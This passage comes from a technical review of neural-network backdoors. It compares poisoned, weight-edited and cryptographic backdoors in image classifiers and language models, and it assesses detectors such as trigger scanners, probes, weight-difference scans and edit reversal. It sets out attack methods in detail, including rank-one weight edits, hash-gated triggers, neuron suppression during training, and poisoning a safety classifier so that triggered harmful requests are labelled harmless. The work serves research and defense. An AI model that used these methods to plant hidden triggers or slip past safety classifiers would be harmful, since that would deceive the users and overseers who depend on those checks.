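The attack by Eggen and colleagues, also from May 2026, uses a direction the network has already learned instead of a random one. To tell deer from horses, a trained network must already have a direction in its internal features that separates the two classes. The attacker finds this direction with a linear classifier and keeps only the direction's largest entries. They then increase the variance of the weights along it in an extra linear layer near the end of the network. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the attacker can merge the extra layer into the output layer and restore the original architecture. An optimized pattern pushes images of deer along the direction until the model labels them as horses.

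The researchers acknowledge that they have no proof of undetectability for this attack. They assume that the defender can estimate the direction, which removes the secret that makes sparse PCA hard. The attack's undetectability is therefore a conjecture. The defender sees one trained model and has to decide whether the variance along a certain direction is too high. Training also creates directions with high variance, so a planted one may look like something the network learned.

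This is plausible, especially for a customer who has no clean model for comparison. But a defender could estimate the separating direction for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and check whether one has more variance than the rest. The defenses in the paper don't include this comparison. The researchers also have no rule for how small the increase in variance must be for the conjecture to hold.

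The experiments covered 16 pairs of original and target classes in ResNet-18 and vision transformer models, on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The trigger succeeded 85 to 100 percent of the time in the backdoored models. But in nine of the 16 pairs, it also succeeded more than half of the time in the clean model. When the attacker wanted the transformer to label cars as trucks, the trigger succeeded 91 percent of the time without the backdoor and 95 percent with it. In such cases the trigger is mostly an adversarial example, and the edit adds little. In another transformer, which classifies blood cells, the edit raised the success rate from 0 to 89 percent.

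Clean accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points in the transformers and by up to 9 in the ResNet-18 models. A customer might notice the largest drop, from 93 to 84 percent on images of tissue.

Neural Cleanse missed all 16 backdoors, a likely result because each trigger is designed for only one original class. Pruning reduced one success rate from 98 to 44 percent, and clipping large weights reduced another from 88 to 35 percent, but many of the backdoors survived both defenses almost unchanged.

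### Why the proofs need control over random numbers

In the random ReLU network, the honest trainer draws the weights from a known distribution, and the attacker replaces that draw with another. Sparse Backdoor creates a known distribution by adding its own noise to trained weights. The latent-space attack has neither kind of known distribution, so its undetectability can't be proved by a reduction from a problem that researchers believe is hard.

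An attacker who only poisons data controls none of the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't obtain one important kind of cryptographic protection. The proof concerns the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. If a model can learn this rule from labeled examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

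To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's backdoored models told new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93 percent. A harder rule multiplied the numbers by 16 secret weights, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. Under this rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50 percent accuracy on new lists, even though the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

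Learned backdoors can still be hard to detect despite this result, because the defender in the proof already has many labeled triggers, while someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none. The result also does not cover attacks that optimize the poisoned inputs against a secret key. It does explain why the known cryptographic backdoors are inserted through the weights or the random numbers used in training.

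A user could take away that control by checking how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a cryptographic proof of correct training isn't enough if the supplier chooses the random numbers, because their white-box attacks tamper only with those numbers and otherwise follow the prescribed algorithm. The user has to provide the random numbers, demand proof that the supplier drew them properly, or have several parties, at least one of them honest, generate them together. These checks help a user who knows exactly which algorithm to run and only needs someone else's computers, but they are much less help to one who also relies on the supplier to design the training.

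## Poisoned and edited backdoors in language models

A language model can also acquire a backdoor from poisoned training text or from a direct edit to its weights. Defenses built for image classifiers are hard to reuse here because a language model has no short list of classes and its trigger consists of words.

### Triggers and targets in text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates text one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. A backdoor can therefore change whole passages of text, not just a label. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests, express a chosen sentiment or write exploitable code. For these attacks, the success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the intended behavior, so evaluators must first define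 how to recognize that behavior.

Neural Cleanse can check every class in turn, but a language model can produce countless replies, and any of them could be the target. Triggers also vary widely, and according to *Lethe* (2025) can be a fixed phrase, several tokens that must all be present, a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style.

Even a fixed phrase is hard to find by searching. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that many vocabularies contain more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10^22 phrases of five tokens. A search also can't change a word gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel.

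### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed roughly the same across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. The poisoned share can therefore be far smaller for a large model, which makes the poisoned documents harder to find by reading a random sample of the data. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning.

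In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied models that screen chatbot requests for harmful content. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open model, to flag requests related to biological harm. The poisoned examples were harmful requests that contained the trigger and were labeled "harmless". About 32 of them were enough to give the backdoor a success rate near 100 percent, whether the training set had 8,000 or 33,000 examples.

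The backdoor sometimes had a side effect that a tester could notice without knowing the trigger. The backdoored classifiers did about as well as clean ones on plain harmful requests, but they missed more harmful requests than clean ones did when the requests came with a prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. The trigger resembled a prompt injection because it claimed to switch off flagging, so the poisoned examples probably taught the classifiers not to flag requests that made similar claims.

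The loss of robustness is an unreliable trace. It often disappeared when Bowers and colleagues put prompt injections, with correct labels, into 1 percent of the harmful and 1 percent of the harmless training examples. About 32 poisoned examples were still enough to implant the backdoor. A developer might well include correctly labeled injections anyway, so the trace could vanish without any effort by the attacker.

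Teaching the classifier to reject near-copies of the trigger also helped preserve robustness, but the attack then needed 256 poisoned examples and 256 near-copies. Bowers and colleagues repeated this version on Anthropic's classifier data. With 32 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 67 of 100 harmful requests, and with 128 it worked on all 100. Neither model became much less robust. They trained only one model at each setting. They also used fixed test sets, and human testers who adapt their attacks might have noticed more.

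### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses memorization to find triggers. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the backdoored models the researchers tested reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally precede a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. It then extracts text fragments that keep recurring and scores them as possible triggers. A fragment gets a good score if it has three effects:

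- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to it. Attention measures how much the model draws on one token when it processes another, and a backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the user's request.
- It makes the next tokens more predictable. If a model normally chooses among eight equally likely tokens, its output has an entropy of 3 bits. If a trigger makes one token certain, the entropy is zero.
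- It makes the model's usual reply unlikely.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the replies enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed sentence when triggered, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the five it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked the trigger below the top ten. Many of the 41 models were variants of the same few base models, so they are not 41 independent tests. The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code.

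The scanner relies on memorized poisoned examples because it takes every candidate trigger from the text the model leaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through fine-tuning, and they tested no weight edits. An edit that never trains the model to reproduce poisoned text should leave nothing for the first step to extract, so the scanner would probably miss it. The trigger might still have the same effects on attention and entropy. In that case, a defender with another source of candidates could reuse the scoring step.

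Some learned backdoors may also leak too little for Microsoft's scanner to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 random outputs, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This test used plain sampling instead of the full scanner, so it doesn't show that the scanner would fail. But a trigger defined by topic has no fixed wording that would recur in leaked text. Microsoft also warns in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply.

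The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because learned triggers are often imprecise. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor. By contrast, the handcrafted image backdoor DFBA reacts only to a near-perfect match. The near-copies used by Bowers and colleagues suggest that an attacker can also train for precision by using more poisoned examples.

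### Reading the trigger from a fine-tuned model

A defender who has the original model can look for the trigger without running the suspicious one. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts from the difference between the weights of the suspicious model and those of a trusted reference. If ΔW is this difference for one matrix and x_k is the input that token k normally sends to that matrix, then

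score(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

measures how much the matrix's response to the token differs between the two models. The method averages this score over the matrices that receive the token's representation at each point in the early layers.

A high score alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, because any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than others. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts from each token's score its average across clean fine-tuned models and divides by the standard deviation. A score of 15 for a token with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 then stands out more than a score of 40 for a token with a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 4.

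In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models of about 360 million parameters each. Khilar had not used these trigger designs to develop the statistic.

The method fails when an attacker knows the statistic and trains the model to keep it low. In eight such models, the trigger never came first in the combined ranking, although the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy didn't change. It is also unclear whether the trace exists in large models. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned adapters (small sets of added weights) that ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one every time at 1.5 billion parameters but only 65 percent of the time at 7 billion. Guessing would give 50 percent.

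A scan can also find a trace of a backdoor without finding the mechanism that makes it work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. In another case, the scan still ranked a model's trigger first even though the backdoor no longer worked.

### Probes on activations

A defender can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others showed in 2024 that probes can accurately detect when a deliberately backdoored model is about to misbehave. But Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods require prompts that activate the backdoor, which someone scanning an unknown model doesn't have. A probe could still monitor a model in use and raise an alarm when an attacker enters the trigger.

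*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which fixed triggers make the model continue an English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But features that detect the trigger did not always control the behavior, so switching off the best detector may leave the backdoor working.

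A probe can also fail if it measures the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model in which a Latin phrase triggers a switch from English to French. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English in the middle and late layers, because the trigger's signal was in a direction that these probes don't measure.

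Learned backdoors can also share parts of the network with normal behavior. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads (units that move information between tokens) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the output language. Their reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model. Removing the trigger's heads could therefore damage the model's normal use of language.

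These studies all used learned backdoors, so they don't show how well probes work on edited models.

### Editing a layer's key-value mapping

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, insert a backdoor with a technique that other researchers developed for correcting facts in language models. Each layer of such a model contains a small network with two matrices. The first helps turn a token's representation into a list of numbers called the key, k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into another list, the value:

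v = Wk

The layer adds this value to the representation that it passes on. To change what the model does after a trigger, an attacker can change the value that W returns for the trigger's key. In the simplest case, the new matrix is

W' = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

where v* is the desired value and kᵀ is the key written as a row. The new matrix returns exactly v* for the key k. It returns the old value for any key perpendicular to k, and a key of the same length with a cosine of 0.1 receives only a tenth of the change.

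The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. BadEdit needs a slightly larger change because the trigger's key varies with the surrounding text. It computes several keys from 15 poisoned examples, optimizes values to produce the target output, and edits the weights while limiting the effect on keys from ordinary text.

The edited matrices contain 31 million of GPT2-XL's 1.5 billion parameters, or about 2 percent. After the edit, the share of exactly correct answers on a set of conversational questions unrelated to the attack fell only from 44.5 to 44.3 percent. Poisoned fine-tuning on a full dataset reduced it to 31.6 percent, but Li and colleagues had poisoned half of that dataset. Khilar's poisoned models kept their clean accuracy, so a learned backdoor doesn't have to cause such damage.

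Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored models on the entire clean training set for the task. The table shows attack success rates before and after fine-tuning for sentiment classification (SST-2) and news classification (AGNews). Logit anchoring is a form of poisoned training that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a clean model.

| Model and task | Ordinary poisoning | Logit anchoring | BadEdit |
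|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 74% → 22% | 55% → 29% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT2-XL, AGNews | 31% → 3% | 85% → 35% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-J, SST-2 | 95% → 0% | 90% → 44% | 100% → 89% |
| GPT-J, AGNews | 0% → 0% | 87% → 18% | 100% → 85% |

BadEdit's backdoors lasted much longer, but this was not a matched comparison. The poisoned models also had only 15 examples to learn from, and several of their backdoors were weak from the start. With the full dataset, poisoning succeeded at least 98 percent of the time, but Li and colleagues don't report how well those backdoors worked after clean fine-tuning. Khilar found that learned backdoors still worked 99 percent of the time after one epoch of clean fine-tuning.

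The backdoor's durability under fine-tuning may come more from its rare trigger than from how it was inserted. A clean example with the key q changes the value for the trigger's key k in proportion to q · k, which is close to zero if ordinary text never produces a key similar to k. Fine-tuning therefore hardly changes that value, much as it can't change a silent neuron. A learned backdoor with an equally rare trigger could survive for the same reason.

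### Finding and reversing low-rank edits

Li and colleagues didn't test whether a detector could recognize their edited models. The best evidence on this comes from research on edited facts. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed one fact at a time with rank-one edits and tried to undo the changes without the original weights or any information about the fact.

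The method breaks the edited matrix into rank-one components and removes the largest. An edit has to be strong to override what the model has already learned, so it may dominate these components. In GPT2-XL, the largest component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components. The table shows how often the model returned to its original answer.

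| Model | After removing one component | Best result, up to 15 components | Edits still active at the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 32% | 63% | 26% |

Youssef and colleagues also trained a model to read an edited matrix and name the new answer, such as the false capital of a country. It was right for 89 to nearly 100 percent of edits, depending on the model and editing method, and for at least 85 percent when the edits involved kinds of fact it had not been trained on. This method could expose a backdoor that always produces the same word, but one that makes replies more negative has no single word to find.

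*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) goes further and reverses chosen edits in a model with 100 edited facts while trying to keep the others. A defender looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which edit to reverse. Neither study tested backdoors. BadEdit spreads its change over several layers and keys, so that change may be harder to isolate than a single edited fact.

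An edit is much easier to detect with the original model. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones shows that BadEdit changed only a few matrices. Each change also has a rank of at most about 30, because BadEdit uses 15 poisoned examples and their 15 clean counterparts, while the maximum possible rank for these matrices in GPT2-XL is 1,600. Low rank alone doesn't prove that someone inserted a backdoor, because LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, also makes low-rank changes.

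Khilar's scan uses the same subtraction but would probably miss BadEdit. It checks only matrices that receive a token's representation directly, while BadEdit changes the small network's second matrix, which receives the key, so the scanned matrices would be identical to the originals. A defender would have to scan the second matrix too and compute the keys that different tokens produce.

### A circuit that hides its trigger

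An attacker can make the trigger practically impossible to recover. Kaneko describes 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote a cryptographic check for the trigger directly into a language model's weights. Such a check could use a hash function, which turns any text into a number but is practically impossible to reverse. The check would hash the input and activate the backdoor only if the result matched a stored number. A defender could read that number and still be unable to find the phrase that produces it.

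Trigger reconstruction would fail because a nearly correct phrase has a completely different hash, so a search gets no signal that it is close. Microsoft's scanner would have no poisoned examples to extract. The circuit that computes the hash may still be detectable, because hashing takes many exact logical steps, and weights that carry them out may look very different from trained ones. Someone with the original model could also find the changed weights by subtraction. Kaneko distinguishes recovering the trigger rule from detecting or removing a backdoor. A defender who located the circuit could delete it without learning the phrase.

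### No direct comparison of poisoned and edited models

No published study appears to have run the same detector on poisoned and edited language models. BadEdit compares the two only on whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor, and its poisoned models had too little data for a fair comparison. A better test would insert the same rare trigger and fixed reply into copies of one model, once by poisoned fine-tuning and once by editing, and match their attack success rates. Running Microsoft's scanner on both copies would show whether the edited one leaks nothing. Removing the largest components from both would show whether the edit is easier to reverse than a learned backdoor.

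## Whether gradient descent makes learned backdoors more visible

Hong and colleagues compared poisoned and handcrafted image classifiers. They hypothesize that the two differ because poisoning creates a large region of low loss around the trigger, which a search easily finds, while handcrafting creates a narrow one.

If gradient descent itself makes learned backdoors easier to detect, an attacker who wants to hide a backdoor should edit the weights directly rather than train the backdoor in. But Hong's team tried to conceal only the handcrafted backdoors, so a fair test also needs backdoors that an attacker has trained to be hard to detect.

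### Wide and narrow regions

The loss depends on both the image and the weights, so "loss surface" can mean how the loss varies with the image when the weights are fixed (input space, where Neural Cleanse and PGD search) or with the weights when the images are fixed (weight space, where training takes place). The hypothesis is about input space, because a defender searching for a trigger doesn't change the weights.

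The two-pixel backdoor described earlier has a narrow region. Its trigger is a black first pixel and a white second pixel, and it adds 10 · ReLU(0.5 − D) to the target logit, where D is the sum of the two pixels' distances from their trigger values. This signal is 5 at the trigger and falls to zero once D reaches 0.5. A backdoor with a wide region might add 2.5 · ReLU(2 − D) instead, which is also 5 at the trigger but doesn't reach zero until D is 2, its maximum. If the pixel values are 0.8 and 0.3, D is 1.5. The narrow backdoor adds nothing there, so a gradient-based search gets no guidance from it. The wide one adds 1.25, and its signal grows as the pixels move toward the trigger.

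A wide region also pushes some clean images toward the target class, so training on clean images should keep it from becoming too wide. But the ordinary loss has no term that rewards the narrowest possible region.

### Where adversarial examples end up

More direct evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who found that the errors PGD caused favored the target class in poisoned models but not in handcrafted ones. PGD pushed each image away from its correct class without aiming for any other. If the target class has an unusually large region of low loss, more of these images should end up there. The result is an average over ten models of each kind per dataset, so one odd network can't explain it.

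Another possible cause is the mix of labels. Hong and colleagues poisoned 5 to 20 percent of the training images. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, poisoning a random 10 percent raises the target class's share of the labels from 10 to 19 percent. A network trained on these labels might predict the target class whenever an image is ambiguous, even without a large region around the trigger. A researcher could test this by training clean models with as many extra ordinary images of the target class as there were poisoned images, and checking whether their errors also shift toward that class.

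An even better test would measure the width of the region by fading the trigger in gradually and recording how strong it has to be before the model outputs the target class. If the hypothesis is right, poisoned models should respond to a much fainter trigger than handcrafted ones. Hong and colleagues don't report this measurement.

### Curvature in weight space

The other test uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue measures the curvature of the loss in the direction where the loss curves most. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance r in that direction raises the loss by about half the eigenvalue times r². For a distance of 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.15 if the eigenvalue is 30 and by about 0.005 if it is 1.

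Earlier research found that this eigenvalue is typically large once training has reached a minimum. Hong and colleagues therefore computed it on training images with and without the trigger. If both values are large and similar, the model has probably learned from images with the trigger. They used fully connected networks, and the table shows averages over 100 computations, each on 128 random images.

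| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned, clean images | Poisoned, with trigger | Handcrafted, clean images | Handcrafted, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 2.42 | 0.77 | 2.60 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, checkerboard | 2.81 | 2.87 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| SVHN, square | 30.86 | 15.31 | 33.87 | 17.91 |
| SVHN, checkerboard | 32.80 | 33.03 | 34.06 | 10.58 |
| SVHN, random pattern | 35.70 | 10.40 | 33.81 | 1.21 |

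On images with the MNIST square, the handcrafted model's value is 77 times smaller than the poisoned model's. In three other cases it is 3 to 9 times smaller, but for the SVHN square it is slightly larger, with the poisoned model's value 0.85 times the handcrafted model's. Hong and colleagues suspect that the square also occurs in some ordinary SVHN images. However, they had made the square blue because some of these images already have a white corner, so their explanation requires that some have a blue corner too.

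The values also vary widely, with a standard deviation above the average for all five handcrafted models on images with the trigger. For the SVHN square, the average is 17.91 and the standard deviation is 49.57. Averages over 100 repetitions are more reliable than these deviations suggest, but a defender who ran the test once could get a very different result. Only the images changed between repetitions, so the results don't show whether another network with the same kind of backdoor would behave similarly.

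The test works poorly even on the poisoned models. The value with the trigger is similar to the clean value only for the checkerboard triggers. For the other three triggers, it is between 29 and 50 percent of the clean value. With the SVHN square, it is 50 percent for the poisoned model and 53 percent for the handcrafted one, so a defender couldn't tell the two models apart.

These results only weakly support the hypothesis, because they measure curvature in weight space, not how wide the region around the trigger is in input space. Hong and colleagues describe the handcrafted minimum as "sharp", although its smaller eigenvalue means a flatter surface. Both can be true, since a surface can be sharp in input space and flat in weight space.

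A difference in confidence could explain the smaller values. In a two-class network, the curvature with respect to a last-layer weight is p(1 − p)h², where h is the activation that the weight multiplies and p is the probability the network assigns to the labeled class. If h is 1, the curvature is 0.0099 when p is 99 percent and 0.0001 when p is 99.99 percent, 99 times smaller. If the triggered images are labeled with the target class, a backdoor that adds more to the target logit could therefore produce a ratio of 77 however wide its region is.

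Fine-tuning also changed the values without disabling the backdoors. After five epochs on clean images, the value for the handcrafted MNIST checkerboard rose from 0.75 to 2.51, close to that model's value of 2.41 on clean images. The poisoned model's value fell from 2.87 to 1.52, compared with 2.61 on clean images. The test would now flag the handcrafted model rather than the poisoned one, although both triggers still worked 100 percent of the time.

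Like the trigger-activated change, this test also requires the true trigger, so it isn't a practical detection method anyway.

### Suppressing prominent neurons during training

Gradient descent does not necessarily make learned backdoors conspicuous. Grond, an attack by Xu and colleagues, shows that an attacker who controls the training can avoid at least some of the usual traces.

Grond's trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image. The attacker uses gradients from a separate, clean model to find a pattern that pushes images toward the target class, then adds it to some training images of that class without changing their labels. The backdoor can therefore build on features the network needs anyway.

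The attacker also suppresses prominent neurons. After every epoch, the training program computes each channel's Lipschitz bound and, where the bound is unusually high, replaces the channel's weights with the average weights of its layer. Gradient descent then continues, and over many epochs the backdoor spreads across the network instead of concentrating in a few channels. When Xu and colleagues used the true trigger to find and prune the neurons that reacted most to it, clean accuracy fell, which didn't happen with most older attacks.

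The resets are direct edits to the weights, so Grond doesn't rely on gradient descent alone. But the resets only remove prominent channels, and gradient descent builds the backdoor that remains.

A trained backdoor can be much harder to remove than a handcrafted one. With 5 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, which is half of the target class, the trained backdoor Grond succeeded 98.04 percent of the time before any defense. Its success rate averaged 91.71 percent after the four pruning defenses and 93.44 percent after the five fine-tuning defenses. The lowest of the nine results was 80.07 percent, after FT-SAM, which reduces large weight norms. In the same tests, all four pruning defenses defeated DFBA, the handcrafted backdoor with one neuron per layer.

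The evidence on detection is less clear. Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of 20 Grond models at this poisoning rate, and 1 of 20 at a rate of 0.5 percent. But Neural Cleanse looks for small patches, so it would probably miss many triggers that cover the whole image, with or without suppression. Xu and colleagues tried four other detectors, which found at most 5 of 20 models at any poisoning rate. All five detectors try to reconstruct the trigger, so the results don't show whether a detector based on weight statistics would find Grond.

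### With and without suppression

In the most informative experiment, Xu and colleagues trained InceptionNeXt, a recent convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with Grond's trigger, once with suppression and once without. The trigger worked 97 percent of the time in both models, and their clean accuracy differed by less than 1 percentage point. After FT-SAM, the trigger's success rate was 92.02 percent in the model trained with suppression and 2.37 percent in the model trained without it.

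This is close to a matched comparison of two levels of concealment. Both backdoors were installed by gradient descent and had the same trigger, architecture and initial success rate, yet the results differ by 90 points. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned and handcrafted models, the difference was never more than 6 points. Their fine-tuning was much milder than FT-SAM, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. Still, the effort put into concealment can clearly matter a great deal even when the insertion method stays the same.

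In this experiment, Grond's trigger had a success rate of 2.37 percent after FT-SAM, which suggests that it does very little in this network without a backdoor. Because the trigger resembles an adversarial example, it might have worked on a clean model too, and removing the backdoor would then not have removed the effect.

Suppression doesn't help against every defense. CLP, which prunes channels with high Lipschitz bounds, left the success rate at 97 percent in both InceptionNeXt models. The AdvDoor attack uses the same trigger as Grond, but without suppression. On photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, AdvDoor still had a success rate of 99 percent after FT-SAM, compared with 95 percent for Grond. But I-BAU, which trains the model to resist harmful changes to the input, reduced AdvDoor's success rate to 61 percent and Grond's only to 88 percent.

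The choice of trigger can matter as much as suppression. On a smaller InceptionNeXt, Grond's success rate after FT-SAM was 90 percent when the attacker had computed the trigger on the same type of network, but 2 percent when the trigger had been computed on a ResNet-18. When Xu and colleagues used a small picture of a car as the trigger, FT-SAM reduced the success rate to between 7 and 31 percent despite the suppression.

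Whether Grond survives FT-SAM also depends on the labels and architecture. When the attacker poisoned 5 percent of the data and changed the labels to the target class, FT-SAM reduced Grond's success rate from 100 percent to zero. On DenseNet-121, the success rate after FT-SAM was 17 to 24 percent, even though the attacker had kept the original labels. Grond is good evidence that gradient descent can produce a well-hidden backdoor, but suppression alone doesn't guarantee one.

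### Hiding poisoned images among clean ones

An attacker who only supplies training data can't reset channels after each epoch. Xu and colleagues tried to replace this suppression by adding correctly labeled poisoned images from other classes, hoping to weaken the backdoor's effect on the weights. The best version of the attack succeeded 91 percent of the time before CLP and 6 percent after.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, had more success with a similar idea against a different kind of defense. They wanted to hide poisoned images from a defender who has the training data and inspects latent representations, the activations that enter a model's last layer. In a model trained on poisoned data, the poisoned images usually cluster separately from the real members of the target class. One likely reason is that the trigger's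 signal has to outweigh everything else in the image. Another is that the network can learn the trigger as a shortcut, without using the features it needs for the normal task.

To reduce this separation, Qi and colleagues left some of the images with the trigger correctly labeled. The network then can't fit the training data using only the trigger and has to combine it with other features of the image. Qi and colleagues also used weaker and more varied triggers in training than in the attack, which kept the success rate from falling too far.

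They measured the separation with the silhouette score. If an image is at an average distance a from its own group and b from the other group, its score is

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Distances of 3 and 4 give a score of 0.25, while distances of 3.6 and 4 give 0.10. Average scores for six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.26 to 0.47. The new attacks scored 0.11 with a blended picture as the trigger (Adap-Blend) and 0.09 with patches (Adap-Patch).

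SPECTRE, the strongest of the four clustering defenses tested, removed at least 96 percent of the poisoned images from each ordinary attack, but only 7 percent of those from Adap-Blend and none from Adap-Patch. After the model was retrained on the filtered data, these two attacks still succeeded 69 and 95 percent of the time, while the ordinary ones succeeded at most 8 percent of the time. So an attacker can reduce a typical trace of learned backdoors by changing only the training data, while the victim trains the model as usual.

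The correctly labeled images helped hide the backdoor but made the attack less successful. Without them, Adap-Blend succeeded 89 percent of the time before filtering, but SPECTRE removed 67 percent of the mislabeled images. With as many correctly labeled as mislabeled images, the success rate before filtering was 76.5 percent. With three times as many, SPECTRE removed none of the mislabeled images, but the success rate fell to 56.5 percent.

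The attacks used 150 mislabeled images and became much easier to detect when that number approached 1,000. Even with 150, Qi and colleagues could see a difference between poisoned and clean images when they drew the best dividing line using labels that showed which images were poisoned. A defender doesn't have those labels, but a better clustering method might find some of that difference.

### Later tests of the adaptive attacks

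A defender who has only the finished model can't cluster the training images and must use other defenses, which may still work on a backdoor that hides from SPECTRE. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Adap-Blend's success rate averaged 66 percent after pruning and 33 percent after fine-tuning, and three of the nine defenses reduced it to 7 percent or less. But they poisoned 2,500 images, and Qi and colleagues found that concealment began to fail at a far smaller number.

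Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, poisoned only 50 images and still found both attacks easy to remove. They repaired models by fine-tuning them on trusted images, changing the arrangement of their latent representations while keeping the weights close to their original values. With trusted images equal to 1 percent of CIFAR-10, this repair reduced both attacks' success rates to zero and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, it needed 2.5 percent to bring both rates to 5 percent or less.

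Adap-Patch's concealment worked better against CT, a defense that Qi and colleagues had not targeted. CT mixes the suspicious training data with clean images that have random labels. This disrupts normal classification but leaves the link between trigger and target class intact, so CT flags the images whose labels the model still predicts correctly. Xu and colleagues found that CT detected all 150 poisoned images from BadNets, a simple patch attack, but only 86 of 150 from Adap-Patch. It also flagged 3,825 clean images in the Adap-Patch test, compared with 222 in the BadNets test.

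### Detectability and robustness

An attacker who poisons data also has to decide how many images to poison, and Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that poisoning more makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

One way to detect backdoors is to repair a copy of the model, then search for a pattern that makes the original assign images to one class but leaves the copy's answers correct. Searches like Neural Cleanse often find patterns that would fool any model. Comparing against the repaired copy helps exclude these patterns, since they should fool both versions.

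Lukas and Kerschbaum measure detectability as the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. This probability is 0.5 for a detector that is no better than chance and 1 for a perfect detector. The table shows results for a small patch trigger.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
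| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

With five poisoned images, the CIFAR-10 backdoor worked most of the time, and the detector did little better than guessing. When the ImageNet backdoor was about as hard to detect, it rarely worked. The trade-off between how often a backdoor works and how easily it is detected therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

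The effect on removal was smaller on CIFAR-10. Repairing a model trained with 10 poisoned images lowered clean accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 2 points for a model trained with 2,000. A defender who accepted a loss of 2 points could remove the backdoor from either model.

Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to remove. They didn't test Narcissus, a clean-label attack that was hard to remove in tests by Xu and colleagues. Those tests didn't measure how easily a detector finds Narcissus, so it is unknown whether Narcissus is an exception.

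### Where training stores the backdoor

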